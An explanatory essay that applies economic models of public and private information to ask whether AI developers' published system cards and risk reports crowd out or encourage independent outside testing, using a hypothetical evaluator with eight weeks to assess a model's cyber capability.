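# How AI developers' published evaluations affect independent testing

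## Developer reports, outside tests and the question between them

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release and publish some of the results. They look for abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping to make biological weapons, and for signs of unintended behavior. Outside evaluators test the same models, usually with fewer staff and much less access. Many of them choose what to test after the developer has published its own results.

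Given those results, an evaluator might skip a capability because the developer has already measured it, test it because the published number looks doubtful, or turn to a risk the developer left out. Economists argue that public information can reduce how much information people gather for themselves, an effect they call "crowding out". Nobody appears to have measured this effect in AI evaluation, so the evidence has to come from economic models, financial markets and what AI evaluators have done.

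### What developers publish

A system card is a developer's account of how it tested a new model and what it found. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, the day it released the model. The card covers how Astra handles harmful requests, how well it resists jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), whether it stays within the limits its users set, and what it can do in biology, cybersecurity and AI research. It ends with a summary of the safeguards, taken from a longer internal document that OpenAI does not publish because some details would help attackers. On 22 September OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health evaluations because it had configured the original runs wrongly.

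A risk report covers more ground and comes out less often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company, which makes the Claude models, to publishing one every three to six months, even if it has released nothing new. Each report must describe how Anthropic thinks its models could cause a catastrophe, the evidence on what the models can do, and the protections in place. Anthropic then judges how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify it. Readers therefore get an argument as well as scores, but Anthropic may redact material to protect trade secrets or public safety. It promises an outside review when a report covers a model capable of automating AI research and is so heavily redacted that the public could not judge its conclusions.

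Anthropic's first report under its current policy is over a hundred pages long but covers only "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes the added transparency but notes that the reports "still largely rely on self-reporting". The same is true of system cards. Both count here as developer reports, meaning evaluation results that a developer publishes about its own model.

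### A cyber result and an evaluator with eight weeks

The cybersecurity results for Astra show the kind of information outside evaluators have to work with. OpenAI ran the model on ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which a model has to turn each of 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into a working attack. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. But OpenAI warned that the score may be too high, because the model may have seen old vulnerabilities during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different known flaw and exploited that instead.

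OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack current software in a lab, where it built working exploits against a widely used browser and an operating system kernel, both hardened (configured with extra defences). Irregular, a security company that tested Astra in cooperation with OpenAI, used its own challenges on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not successfully attack any fully hardened target.

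That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's result on the hardened kernel in its lab. OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened", and their set-ups differed. OpenAI gave the model web access and up to 64 subagents, while Irregular's test environments had no public internet. Neither has named the products, understandably, because the flaws may still be unpatched. Readers cannot tell which difference explains the gap in results.

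Now suppose a small non-profit reads all this the day after release. It has eight weeks of staff time before its next commitment, and it has to decide how many of them to spend on Astra's cyber capability. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the developer has published one figure, the share of some defined class of attacks that the model can carry out, and the non-profit would be estimating the same share. (Irregular was in a different position. It did its testing before the system card existed, so the card cannot have changed its plans.)

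### Who tests from outside, and with what access

Real non-profits like the one in the example include METR, which studies how well models work autonomously, and SecureBio, which tests for biological risk. Irregular, a company, also tests models, as do academics and government institutes, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification, estimated that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide.

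What these evaluators can learn depends heavily on what developers let them see. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, reviewed the field as it stood at the end of 2025 and found that most evaluators had the same access as any member of the public. They describe access in four grades:

- Black-box access lets an evaluator send inputs to a model and read the outputs.
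- Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) or the probabilities behind its choice of words.
- White-box access opens up the model completely, including its weights, the learned numbers that make it what it is.
- Outside-the-box access is to things around the model, such as training data, internal documents, or a "helpful-only" version that lacks the usual refusals.

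The boundaries are not quite settled. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that black-box testers sometimes see the chain of thought. They also treat information about the model and time to test it as separate dimensions, which seems right, because an evaluator can see a lot of a model but have too little time to test it. Time is often the tightest constraint. AISI and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. NPR reported that SecureBio agreed to five business days with Astra and got four. The standard that several evaluators have adopted suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty.

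Even a government institute needs developers' permission to test their models. AISI tested Astra before release, but Anthropic gave nobody outside the United States early access to its Mythos 5.1 model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A British minister has since said that the institute is testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Embedded assessments are at the other extreme, with evaluators working inside a company and having access like an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that METR piloted the first of these in March 2026.

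### What outside tests are for

Outside tests serve different purposes, and a developer's report affects each one differently. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the large developers, distinguishes confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

In confirmation, an outsider checks the developer's own assessment. The outsider can re-run the developer's tests, examine whether they measure what they are meant to measure, or check whether the conclusions follow from the results. METR did this kind of work when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Anthropic's models might commit sabotage. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first real audits in the field.

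The Forum uses "robustness" to mean examining a safety claim with methods other than the developer's. Irregular's challenges are a fair example, since they tested Astra on targets and tasks that Irregular chose.

Outside testers can supplement a developer's evaluations with expertise the developer lacks. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics designed a test in which a model predicts which variants of a virus shell will assemble properly, a skill that OpenAI treats as a stand-in for some dangerous kinds of biological design. Astra scored 0.528, below the provisional warning line of 0.600. OpenAI published the score in its system card.

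The non-profit with eight weeks can no longer do supplementation, because the system card is out. It could re-run ExploitBench as confirmation, which makes sense only because there is a published score to confirm. Or it could write new tasks. The developer has already given some answer to the question those tasks would address, so a published result seems most likely to deter an evaluator from this option.

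### Public signals, private signals and precision

In economics, a "signal" is evidence about something that can't be observed directly. The developer's report is a public signal because everyone can see it. The evidence an evaluator gathers through its own work is a private signal until it is published. Irregular's count of 86 out of 226, for example, was a private signal until OpenAI and Irregular published it.

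Signals come with error, and precision is the usual measure of how little. It is one divided by the variance of the error, the variance being the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth. If σ is the typical size of the error (its standard deviation), then

precision = 1 / σ²

Halving the typical error therefore quadruples the precision. Precision is something like sample size. An evaluator who tests a model on twice as many randomly chosen tasks, all else equal, gets an estimate with half the variance, and so twice the precision.

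This is also why precisions add. Suppose the developer's figure for the share of attacks is typically off by 10 percentage points, and the non-profit's by 5. The variances are 100 and 25, so the precisions are 0.01 and 0.04. They add up to 0.05, which corresponds to a variance of 20 and a typical error of about 4.5 points. This is only slightly better than the non-profit's estimate alone, because most of the precision came from that estimate. The best combined estimate weights each figure by its precision, so the non-profit's gets four times the weight of the developer's. If the developer reports 60% and the non-profit finds 50%, the combined estimate is 52%.

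The sum is only right if the two errors are independent and neither estimate is biased. Real evaluations can break both conditions, since a developer may have reasons to prefer one answer, and two teams that use the same contaminated benchmark will tend to make similar errors.

### Effort, private information and total information

"Does publication reduce outside testing?" can refer to at least three quantities. The first is outside effort, such as the weeks that evaluators spend. The second is the private information that this effort yields, measured as precision. The third is total information, which is the combined precision of prior knowledge, the developer's report and the outside tests. The public has most reason to care about total information, but effort is the easiest to observe, so it is tempting to infer the total from effort.

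In the eight-week example, suppose that before anyone tests Astra, people can use earlier models to guess the share of attacks with a typical error of 20 points. If the precision of that guess counts as one unit, a week of outside testing adds one more, and the developer's report, with its typical error of 10 points, adds four. The table compares hypothetical ways the non-profit could respond to the report, and its last column gives the typical error of an estimate that uses all the evidence.

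| Case | Weeks of outside testing | Private information | Developer's report | Prior knowledge | Total information | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 8 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 6.7 |
| Report, small cut in testing | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 6.3 |
| Report, large cut in testing | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 7.1 |
| Report that makes testing easier | 4 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 13 | 5.5 |

With the small cut, the non-profit spends three fewer weeks on testing and learns three units less, but the public still knows more than it would have without the report. With the large cut, the public knows less. Total information rises whenever the report adds more precision than outside evaluators give up, so in this example the non-profit could cut just under four weeks before the public was worse off. An observer who counted only weeks could not tell whether the public had gained or lost information,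 because testing time falls in both cases.

The last row separates effort from private information. In it, the developer also publishes its harness (the software, tools and settings it uses to run the model on a test). The non-profit no longer has to build its own, so it completes two units a week instead of one. The same work then takes four weeks instead of eight, and nothing is lost provided that the harness does not carry over the developer's errors.

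An evaluation can also take a lot of effort and produce little. Brundage and colleagues list some of the ways evaluators lose time: bugs in a developer's interface that appear only after hours of running a benchmark, low limits on how many requests they may send, and updates to the model midway through testing that make earlier results useless. An evaluator facing these problems might work all eight weeks and end up with three units.

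The totals in the table also assume that the non-profit publishes its results. Until it does, everyone else has only the report and their prior knowledge, which total five units. But Brundage and colleagues point out that when outside testing uses non-public information, developers can have a large say in its timing and scope, and in whether the results are published.

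## How a published result can reduce outside testing

The standard economic model of information gathering implies that, after reading the system card, the non-profit should still spend four of its eight weeks on Astra's cyber capability. The public would then know exactly as much as if the developer had published nothing. Both results depend on assumptions about the evaluator, especially the assumption that it can test as much or as little as it likes.

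### Diminishing returns and four premises

Each extra week of testing improves an estimate by less than the previous one did. The non-profit's first week cuts its typical error from 20 percentage points to about 14, while the fourth cuts it only from 10 to about 9.

Now suppose the developer publishes a figure worth four units. The non-profit's error is then about 9 points before it has tested anything, and its first week of work would reduce that to about 8. That week takes the same staff time as before but removes less than one point of error, when it would have removed almost six before publication. Some of the weeks the non-profit had planned are therefore no longer worth the time.

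This argument has four premises:

- The report answers the question that the evaluator would have tested.
- The evaluator judges the report's reliability correctly.
- The evaluator wants an accurate answer, and its own errors are independent of the developer's.
- The evaluator can vary its effort freely.

None of these is safe to assume. OpenAI's ExploitBench score, for example, concerns known flaws in one JavaScript engine. It tells the non-profit something about attacks on other software, but a non-profit that worries mainly about hospital networks might reasonably carry on as if the score didn't exist. (A report can also send outside effort to a different question, which takes a model with more than one question in it.)

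A system card doesn't state how precise its results are, so readers have to decide how far to discount Astra's perfect score. An evaluator that trusts a published figure too much will stop testing too early, but excessive doubt will lead it to spend weeks testing things it could have taken as known.

"Accurate" here means having the smallest expected squared error, so every improvement is worth something to the evaluator. For someone facing a yes-or-no choice, a small improvement may be worth nothing by itself. An official who is 90% sure that a model is safe to release will not change her mind because of one small test, but that test combined with a second source of evidence might change her decision. Free information can then make paid information more attractive. *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) reports a similar result from a laboratory experiment. When one answer was more likely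 than the other from the start, subjects bought more paid information if they expected to get free information later.

Independence can fail too. If the non-profit borrowed OpenAI's tasks, four weeks of work would add less than four units.

### Where the argument comes from

The argument began in accounting research on whether requiring companies to disclose more would discourage investors from gathering their own information. *The Use of Mathematical Models in Financial Accounting* (Verrecchia 1982) takes three questions from earlier work by Nicholas Gonedes: how public disclosure affects private information gathering, how it affects what investors know overall, and what the answers imply for the choice between disclosure rules. Gonedes argued that the third question can't be settled without answering the first two, and this also applies to disclosure rules for system cards.

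In Verrecchia's model, traders can hold a safe bond or a risky asset with an unknown payoff. They first hear a free public announcement about the payoff. Each trader then decides how much private information to buy, trades on it, and collects the payoff. The traders' prior beliefs have a precision of one, and the errors in the announcement and in everyone's private information are independent. This is close to the non-profit's situation, except that traders also learn from the market price, which partly reveals what the others have learned. An AI evaluator has no such price and depends on other evaluators publishing or sharing their results.

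Verrecchia offered his results "more as a pedagogical device than as provocative new results". He took the amount of disclosure as given, so his model cannot explain why a company discloses what it does. Douglas Diamond examined that decision in *Optimal Release of Information by Firms* (1985). He argued that shareholders can all be better off when a firm publishes information, partly because they no longer each pay to find out the same thing.

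Aoyagi's *The Crowding-in Effect of Public Information on Private Information Acquisition* lists both among the analyses that established crowding out. Aoyagi adds that most of this literature assumes either a perfectly competitive market or a trader who must choose between being fully informed and staying uninformed. The second assumption is very different from letting people buy as much information as they like.

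*Information Acquisition and Welfare* (Colombo, Femminis and Pavan, 2014) puts the idea into a much more general framework, in which people choose how much private information to gather and then act, and their payoffs can depend on other people's actions as well as on the unknown fact. Szkup's 2012 discussion of an earlier version sets out the central formula. The precision that people gather privately equals a term that shrinks as information gets more expensive, minus the precision they already have from prior knowledge and public information. The amount subtracted is larger if people want to match each other's actions. If they don't, and the cost per unit of precision is constant, each unit of public precision reduces private precision by one unit.

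### Testing in small amounts

A version with one evaluator and one question is enough to show how this works. Let prior knowledge have precision 1, the developer's report precision q, and the evaluator's own tests precision x. Each unit of x costs c. The best combined estimate has an expected squared error of 1/(1 + q + x), so the evaluator chooses x to minimise

1/(1 + q + x) + cx

Squared error is scaled so that 1 is the error the evaluator would have with prior knowledge alone. If its first guess is typically off by 20 points, 1 equals 400 squared points. In the same units, c is the smallest reduction in squared error for which the evaluator would do another unit of testing.

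A little more testing cuts the error at a rate of 1/(1 + q + x)² and adds cost at a rate of c. The evaluator should stop when these are equal, which happens when 1 + q + x = 1/√c. Therefore

x = 1/√c − 1 − q

or zero if that is negative. Ui (2022), in *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information*, gives a more general formula for people whose payoffs depend on one another. It reduces to this one when nobody cares what the others do and the remaining constants equal one.

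If c = 0.04, the evaluator in effect aims for a total precision of 1/√c = 5. With no report, it does four units of testing to reach that total. With a report of precision 2, it does only two. Publication raises the total only if the report brings it above 5 without any outside testing. For example, a report of precision 6 would bring the total to 7, and the evaluator would do no testing.

The same reasoning explains why the non-profit tests for four weeks. Its choice of eight weeks without a report makes sense if its target is nine units, with one from prior knowledge and eight from its own testing. If a report provides four units, the non-profit needs only four more from its own testing.

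The evaluator is better off with the report. At c = 0.04, its squared error and testing costs add up to 0.36 without the report (0.20 of error and 0.16 of cost) and 0.28 with it. The public learns the same amount either way, and the evaluator can spend the saved staff time on something else.

All of this assumes the evaluator reads q correctly. If it mistakes a report of precision 2 for one of precision 4, it will think it has already reached its target and will run no tests. The total is then 3, and the public would have been better off without the report.

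Adding more evaluators doesn't change much if they all publish and have the same costs. Each stops when everyone's combined testing reaches five units, so together they do the four units that a single evaluator would have done.

The exact cancellation also occurs when units of precision don't all cost the same. *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition* (Ui, 2022) uses a cost proportional to the reduction in entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so halving the variance costs the same wherever one starts. People who don't care what others do again stop at a fixed level of remaining uncertainty. An extra unit of public information, now measured in units of entropy, therefore displaces exactly one unit of private information, and the total doesn't change.

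### When more testing costs more

Evaluators presumably run the cheapest tests first. Early tests might use software the team already has, while later ones need a specialist or new hardware. Each additional test then costs more than the last, so each test a developer publishes reduces outside testing by less than one test.

Suppose that after x units of testing, a little more costs 0.01x per unit, or 0.04 after four units. With no report, the evaluator still stops at four units, for a total precision of 5. With a report of precision 2, it does about 2.9 units instead of the earlier 2, and total precision rises to about 5.9. The report adds 2 units of precision but displaces about 1.1 units of testing, so the public gains about 0.9.

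This is because the evaluator drops its most expensive tests first. Once it has cut back to two units, further testing costs 0.02 per unit, half of what it cost at four units. Further testing is still worth 0.04 per unit at the old total of 5, so the evaluator gains by going beyond that total.

There is a formula for how much testing a slightly better report displaces. If k is the rate at which the cost of another unit rises (0.01 in this example) and T is total precision, then

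testing displaced per unit of report = 2 / (2 + kT³)

This is exactly one when k is zero, and it starts at about 0.6 in the example. Ui's paper on optimal disclosure states the general result that crowding out is greatest when the cost per unit is constant rather than rising.

### All-or-nothing tests

Some evaluations can't be done in small amounts. An evaluator that wants to know whether a model can take over a company's network may have to build a realistic network before it learns anything. Suppose the only available test has precision 4 and costs 0.3. The evaluator runs the test only if doing so lowers the sum of its squared error and its costs.

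| Report's precision | Evaluator's choice | Squared error | Cost of test | Sum | Total precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Run the test | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 5 |
| 0 | Skip it | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | Run the test | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 7 |
| 2 | Skip it | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 3 |

With no report, the evaluator runs the test and total precision is 5. If the developer publishes a report of precision 2, the evaluator skips the test and total precision is 3. In the cyber example, the typical error rises from about 9 points to nearly 12. The public therefore knows less than if the developer had published nothing, even though the developer's figure was honest and the evaluator read it correctly. The evaluator is better off, at 0.33 instead of 0.50.

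In this example, weak reports do no harm. Up to a precision of about 1.2, the evaluator still runs its test, so the report only adds to the total. Just above that point, the evaluator no longer runs the test, and the total falls from about 6.2 to 2.2. It climbs back to 5 only when the report's precision reaches 4. The most damaging report is therefore one just precise enough to make the outside test not worth running.

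Less outside testing also lowers costs, and Ui's analysis of optimal disclosure counts that saving in favour of publication. Here the saving is 0.3, so the lost accuracy leaves the public worse off overall only if accuracy is worth more than 2.25 times as much to society as to the evaluator. For a dangerous capability, the value of accuracy can easily exceed that threshold, because most of the people who would suffer from a wrong estimate have no say in a small non-profit's budget. Colombo and colleagues make the related point that people can use their information efficiently and still not gather the efficient amount of it.

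*Information disclosure and price discovery* (Tang, 2014) models a financial market in which disclosure can improve or harm market efficiency, depending on how strongly investors' own research responds to it. Outside testing is an extreme case of this sensitivity when a tester must run a test in full or not at all, because a small improvement in the developer's published report can lead the tester to skip the test entirely.

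### Building tests and negotiating access

An evaluator has plenty to do before it learns anything about an AI model. Someone has to write the tasks, set up the software in which the model will run, and check that the model's failures aren't caused by bugs. Irregular's challenges presumably took a lot of work before they produced any scores. An evaluator that wants more access than the public has must also negotiate for it, which may take about as long for a two-day test as for a month's work.

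Even small entry costs like these can stop an evaluator from testing once a report is out. The earlier evaluator, which can test in small amounts at c = 0.04, might also face a one-off cost of 0.1 for negotiating access. With no report, testing reduces its squared error plus testing cost from 1 to 0.36. This gain of 0.64 exceeds the 0.1, so the evaluator negotiates access. After a report of precision 2, testing would reduce the total only from 0.33 to 0.28, a gain of about 0.05, so the evaluator doesn't negotiate. Total precision falls from 5 to 3, even though the evaluator could have tested in any amount.

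Easier access could also bring the testing back. If the developer reduced the cost of negotiating from 0.1 to 0.05, testing would become barely worthwhile for the evaluator, and the total would return to 5.

An evaluator can reuse a test, so it doesn't have to pay to build a new one for every model. Suppose that 0.2 of the 0.3 cost in the all-or-nothing example went on building the test, and that the evaluator had already built it for an earlier model. Running the test now costs only 0.1. After a report of precision 2, the test would still cut the squared error by 0.19, which is more than it costs, so the evaluator runs it and total precision is 7. Irregular could compare Astra with its predecessor on the same challenges, which suggests that at least some outside testers reuse their work.

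A published result is most likely to discourage outside evaluators from testing a capability when none of them has tested it before. The public also has the least to compare the developer's figure with in these cases.

### Evaluators with no time to spare

The analysis so far applies to an evaluator that can do all the testing it wants. Many evaluators can't, and SecureBio's four days with Astra look more like rationing than free choice. Suppose c = 0.04 in the model and the evaluator has the staff for only one unit of testing.

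With no report, the evaluator would like to do four units of testing but can manage only one, and total precision is 2. After a report of precision 2, it would like to do two units and still does one, so total precision rises to 4. After a report of precision 3, it wants to do exactly the one unit it can manage. Reports up to that level therefore displace no testing, and the public gets their full benefit. The evaluator cuts back only when the report's precision is above 3, and it stops testing altogether at 4.

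An evaluator that was already short of time may work just as hard after a developer's report is published as before, even if it learned a great deal from the report. Because the report has brought it closer to the accuracy it wanted, it might turn down extra staff or a longer testing window that it would have accepted earlier. Counting the weeks it worked would not reveal that change.

### Total precision across the cases

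The table shows how total precision changes with the quality of the report in each version of the model.

| Report's precision | Constant cost per unit | Rising cost per unit | All-or-nothing test | At most one unit of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 5.4 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 5.9 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 6.4 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 7.0 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 7 | 8.4 | 7 | 7 |

Total precision falls only in the all-or-nothing column. Other numbers would not make it fall elsewhere, as long as the report answers the evaluator's question, the evaluator judges the report correctly and wants accuracy, and the two sets of errors are independent. Suppose the evaluator can test in small amounts, and each extra unit takes at least as much effort as the last. If total precision fell after publication, a little more testing would be worth more than before. It would also take no more effort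 than before, because the evaluator would be doing less testing. The evaluator would therefore keep testing until total precision returned to its earlier level. So when testing is divisible, the evaluator's cutbacks can cancel the precision gained from a report but cannot leave the total lower than it was without the report.

When a test is all-or-nothing, an outside evaluator can only pay for the whole test or skip it. If the developer's published report is good enough, the evaluator skips the test, even if the public ends up knowing less.

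## When a report moves or encourages outside testing

In the basic model, the evaluator has one question, and the developer has just published an answer to it. Real evaluators have more questions than they can test. If a system card partly answers one, an evaluator can spend the time saved on another. Someone who looked only at the first question would then see less outside testing, even though the evaluator was working as much as before.

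### Two questions and four weeks

Suppose an evaluator has four weeks to estimate how well Astra can attack web browsers and how well it can attack hospital networks. The evaluator starts with a precision of 1 on each question, and each week spent on a question adds one unit of precision to that estimate. Evidence about browsers doesn't help with hospitals. The evaluator wants to minimize the sum of the two error variances.

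With no report, the evaluator spends two weeks on each question. After the developer publishes browser results with a precision of 2, a week of browser testing reduces the error less than a week of hospital testing does, so the evaluator moves one week from browsers to hospitals.

| Case | Weeks on browsers | Weeks on hospitals | Total precision, browsers | Total precision, hospitals | Summed error variance |
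|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Report, same weeks | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.53 |
| Report, one week moved | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0.50 |

Most of the 0.17 improvement comes from the report itself. Moving the week accounts for only about 0.03, but it also lets the public learn more about hospitals, which the developer didn't test.

The shift is larger when an evaluator has more questions to test. If the evaluator has n equally important questions and a fixed number of weeks, each unit of published precision on one question moves 1 − 1/n units of testing to the others. This is half a unit with two questions and 0.9 units with ten. With many questions, a researcher who counted only browser tests would see almost one-for-one displacement, as in the single-question model.

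The evaluator moves time from browsers to hospitals only because it has less time than it wants. At a cost of 0.04 per unit, it would like to do four units on each question, which would take eight weeks. After the report it would still like to do six units in total, so it uses all four of its weeks. An evaluator with eight weeks would respond to the report by spending two on browsers and four on hospitals. Hospitals would get no extra testing, because four weeks was already as much as it thought worthwhile there.

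Skills also limit where evaluators can shift their time. SecureBio's specialists presumably can't spend a spare week attacking browsers, so evaluators can probably shift more easily within a field than between fields.

Moving time can also do harm if the evaluator misjudges the report. Suppose the browser results are worthless, but the evaluator believes their precision is 2 and moves the week. The summed error variance then rises to 0.75, compared with 0.67 if the developer had published nothing. In this example, the results need a true precision of at least 0.4 for the public to be no worse off.

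### Publishing what the decision maker already knows

The choice of question matters even more when people learn from a market price. Goldstein and Yang (2019), in *Good disclosure, bad disclosure*, describe a firm that needs money from creditors. Its prospects depend on the quality of its products and on its competitors. The creditors know a lot about the products, because the firm tells them, but much less about the competition. Speculators have rough private information about both and trade the firm's shares, so the share price reflects both. Creditors can adjust the price for what they already know about the products and learn about the competition from the rest.

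If a rating agency publishes research on the competition, creditors learn something from it directly. But each speculator relies more on the research and less on their own information about competitors, so creditors learn less from the price. Creditors who know less about the competition take less account of it when they lend. The firm's cash flow then depends less on the competition, so speculators have even less reason to trade on what they know about it.

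The creditors' total precision about the competition is the sum of the precisions of their prior knowledge, the published research and what they learn from the price. The table gives this total for a very liquid market, using Goldstein and Yang's formula with the other precisions set to one. "Noise" is trading unrelated to the firm's value.

| Precision of published research | Learned from price, little noise | Total, little noise | Total, heavy noise |
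|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 7.4 | 7.0 |

When there is little noise, creditors are worse off with published research than without it, unless its precision is more than about 6. When there is a lot of noise, creditors learn little from the price even without published research, so they have little to lose. The speculators' private information is equally good in every row, but they trade on less of it.

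Research on the firm's products has the opposite effect. Creditors learn nothing new from it because they already know about the products. But speculators rely less on their own information about products, and their trading depends more on what they know about competitors. In the market with little noise, raising the precision of public information about products from 1 to 3 raises what creditors learn from the price about the competition from 6.6 to 8.5.

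Goldstein and Yang apply this to stress tests of banks. They argue that publishing results on the quality of a bank's loans should help its creditors, who already know a fair amount about the loans. Publishing results on how the bank's links with other institutions might spread losses could harm them, but only if the creditors know little about the subject themselves, the results are noisy, and the market would otherwise have pooled traders' knowledge well.

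AI evaluation has no equivalent of a share price, which combines what outsiders know into one number. An evaluator can publish its browser result and its hospital result separately, so readers don't have to separate them. The danger would be greater if it published only an overall risk grade, because an evaluator that trusted the system card would let it influence the grade, and readers couldn't tell how much of the grade came from the evaluator's own tests.

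The benefit of publishing what people already know carries over more easily. Suppose a government official has excellent information about browser attacks from her own agency and wants to learn about hospitals. In the two-question example, the developer's browser report leads the evaluator to spend another week on hospitals, which raises total precision there from 3 to 4. If the developer had instead published hospital results of the same quality, the evaluator would have moved a week to browsers, and total precision on hospitals would also have been 4. The official therefore gains as much from the browser report, which covers something she already knew, as she would from a hospital report.

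### Results that need interpreting

In all these examples, the report and the outside test can replace each other. They can also be more useful together than apart. For example, an evaluator could measure how much of Astra's perfect ExploitBench score comes from remembering known flaws. That measurement alone wouldn't show how well Astra attacks software, but readers could use it to correct the published score.

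Let θ be Astra's true ability and b the error that memory adds, so that the published score is θ + b. Suppose that, before any checks, the score has a precision of 2 as a guide to θ. The evaluator measures b with precision x and subtracts its estimate from the score. The corrected score has a precision of 2 + x, so

total precision about θ = 1 + 2 + x

Without a published score, the total is 1 no matter how carefully the evaluator measures b. When each unit of checking costs 0.04, the evaluator therefore does no checking without the score and two units with it.

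That is crowding in, but only for this kind of test. Suppose the evaluator can also measure Astra's ability directly at the same cost. If the developer had published nothing, the evaluator would have done four units of direct testing, so total outside testing still falls from four units to two. The total can rise only if checking costs less than direct testing or if the evaluator couldn't test directly, perhaps because it had no realistic targets for Astra to attack.

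Accounting researchers call this combination of public and private evidence a "mosaic". *Public Disclosures and Information Asymmetry* (Cheynel and Levine, 2020) models an informed trader who combines a private signal with what a firm's manager discloses, and can end up with a bigger advantage over other traders than if the manager had said nothing. For example, suppose a firm will be worth 80, 100 or 120, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. A trader notices that the firm's inventory has risen sharply, which happens only when the firm will be worth 80 or 120. The firm may be preparing for strong sales or failing to sell its goods. The expected value is still 100, so the trader has no reason to buy or sell.

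Then everyone in the market learns that the value is not 120. The others revise their estimate to about 93, but the trader, who saw inventory rise, knows that it's 80. If inventory had not risen, the trader would know that it was 100. The inventory observation was useless before this partial disclosure, but the trader can now use it to work out the exact value.

In the working version, Cheynel and Levine's *Public Disclosures and Information Asymmetries*, the trader receives the private signal before the disclosure. The model therefore shows that private evidence can become more valuable, which is a reason to gather more, but not that anyone does so. The published version finds that the trader's advantage is more likely to grow when the manager's information is precise. In the one-question model, by contrast, a more precise report leaves less for the evaluator to do.

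In a 2011 model by Bertomeu, Beyer and Dye, which Cheynel and Levine discuss, a trader doesn't know the firm's value but does know whether the manager has received information about it. When the manager says nothing, the trader can tell whether the manager is withholding information. Similarly, an evaluator who knew which tests a developer had run could tell whether a result missing from a system card had been withheld or the test had never been run. Embedded assessments might provide that knowledge, since the evaluators can see internal documents.

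In Kim and Verrecchia's 1994 model, traders can gather information only after an earnings announcement. Skilled analysts can learn more from the announcement than others, so differences in knowledge can grow. Cheynel and Levine doubt that this advantage would last long, because so many people study earnings. A short-lived advantage is no problem for an evaluator that wants the public to be better informed, and might even be a sign of success.

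### Effects that depend on trading

Traders may also gather information because they expect an announcement. McNichols and Trueman showed this in a 1994 model, summarised by Aoyagi, with trading both before and after the announcement. Suppose a trader is deciding whether to investigate if a firm is undervalued, and would have to sell any shares she buys by next month. Finding out that it is undervalued is worth something to her only if other people find out before she sells. An announcement due next week makes that more likely, so she has more reason to investigate now.

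An evaluator that wants accuracy has no such deadline. If it expects a report of precision 2 next week, it should do two units of testing instead of four, just as if the report were already out. Evaluators who care about their reputation might still have a reason to test early, because if the developer's report confirms a finding they have already published, it shows within days that their methods work. This is a guess about their motives and doesn't follow from the trading model.

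In Aoyagi's own model, a trader's orders are large enough to move the price. Market makers, who set the price, can't distinguish her orders from those of people trading for unrelated reasons. They raise the price when they see more buying, in case she knows something. The better her information, the more strongly they react, which reduces what she can earn from it.

A public announcement gives the market makers another source of information, so they react less to orders. The trader can then buy or sell more before the price moves against her, which makes private information more valuable to her. But the market makers also learn part of what she knows from the announcement, which makes private information less valuable. The first effect is larger when announcements are imprecise, and the second is larger once they are precise enough. As precision increases, she therefore buys more private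 information at first and then less.

If each unit of precision costs the same, the turning point in Aoyagi's model comes when prior and public information together are half as precise as the buyer's private signal. Suppose prior knowledge has a precision of 1 and the buyer would buy 8 units of private precision with no public announcement. She buys about 9.5 units after an announcement of precision 3, but about 7.3 after one of precision 15.

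This effect doesn't carry over directly to evaluators, because they don't trade. The non-profit's estimate of Astra's ability is no less useful after others react to it. A company that sold confidential test results to investors might be closer to Aoyagi's case, since its clients would care how quickly prices moved. Aoyagi developed the model to explain why analysts who sell research also give some of it away.

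### Tools that make testing cheaper

Developers can publish tools along with their results. Suppose a developer publishes a report of precision 2 and the software behind it, and the software cuts the evaluator's cost per unit from 0.04 to 0.01. In the basic model, the evaluator's target for total precision is 1/√c, so it rises from 5 to 10. With one unit from prior knowledge and two from the report, the evaluator does

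x = 10 − 1 − 2 = 7

units of testing. It would have done four if the developer had published nothing, and two if it had published only the report. Private information rises even though the evaluator spends less, because seven units at 0.01 cost 0.07 while four at 0.04 cost 0.16.

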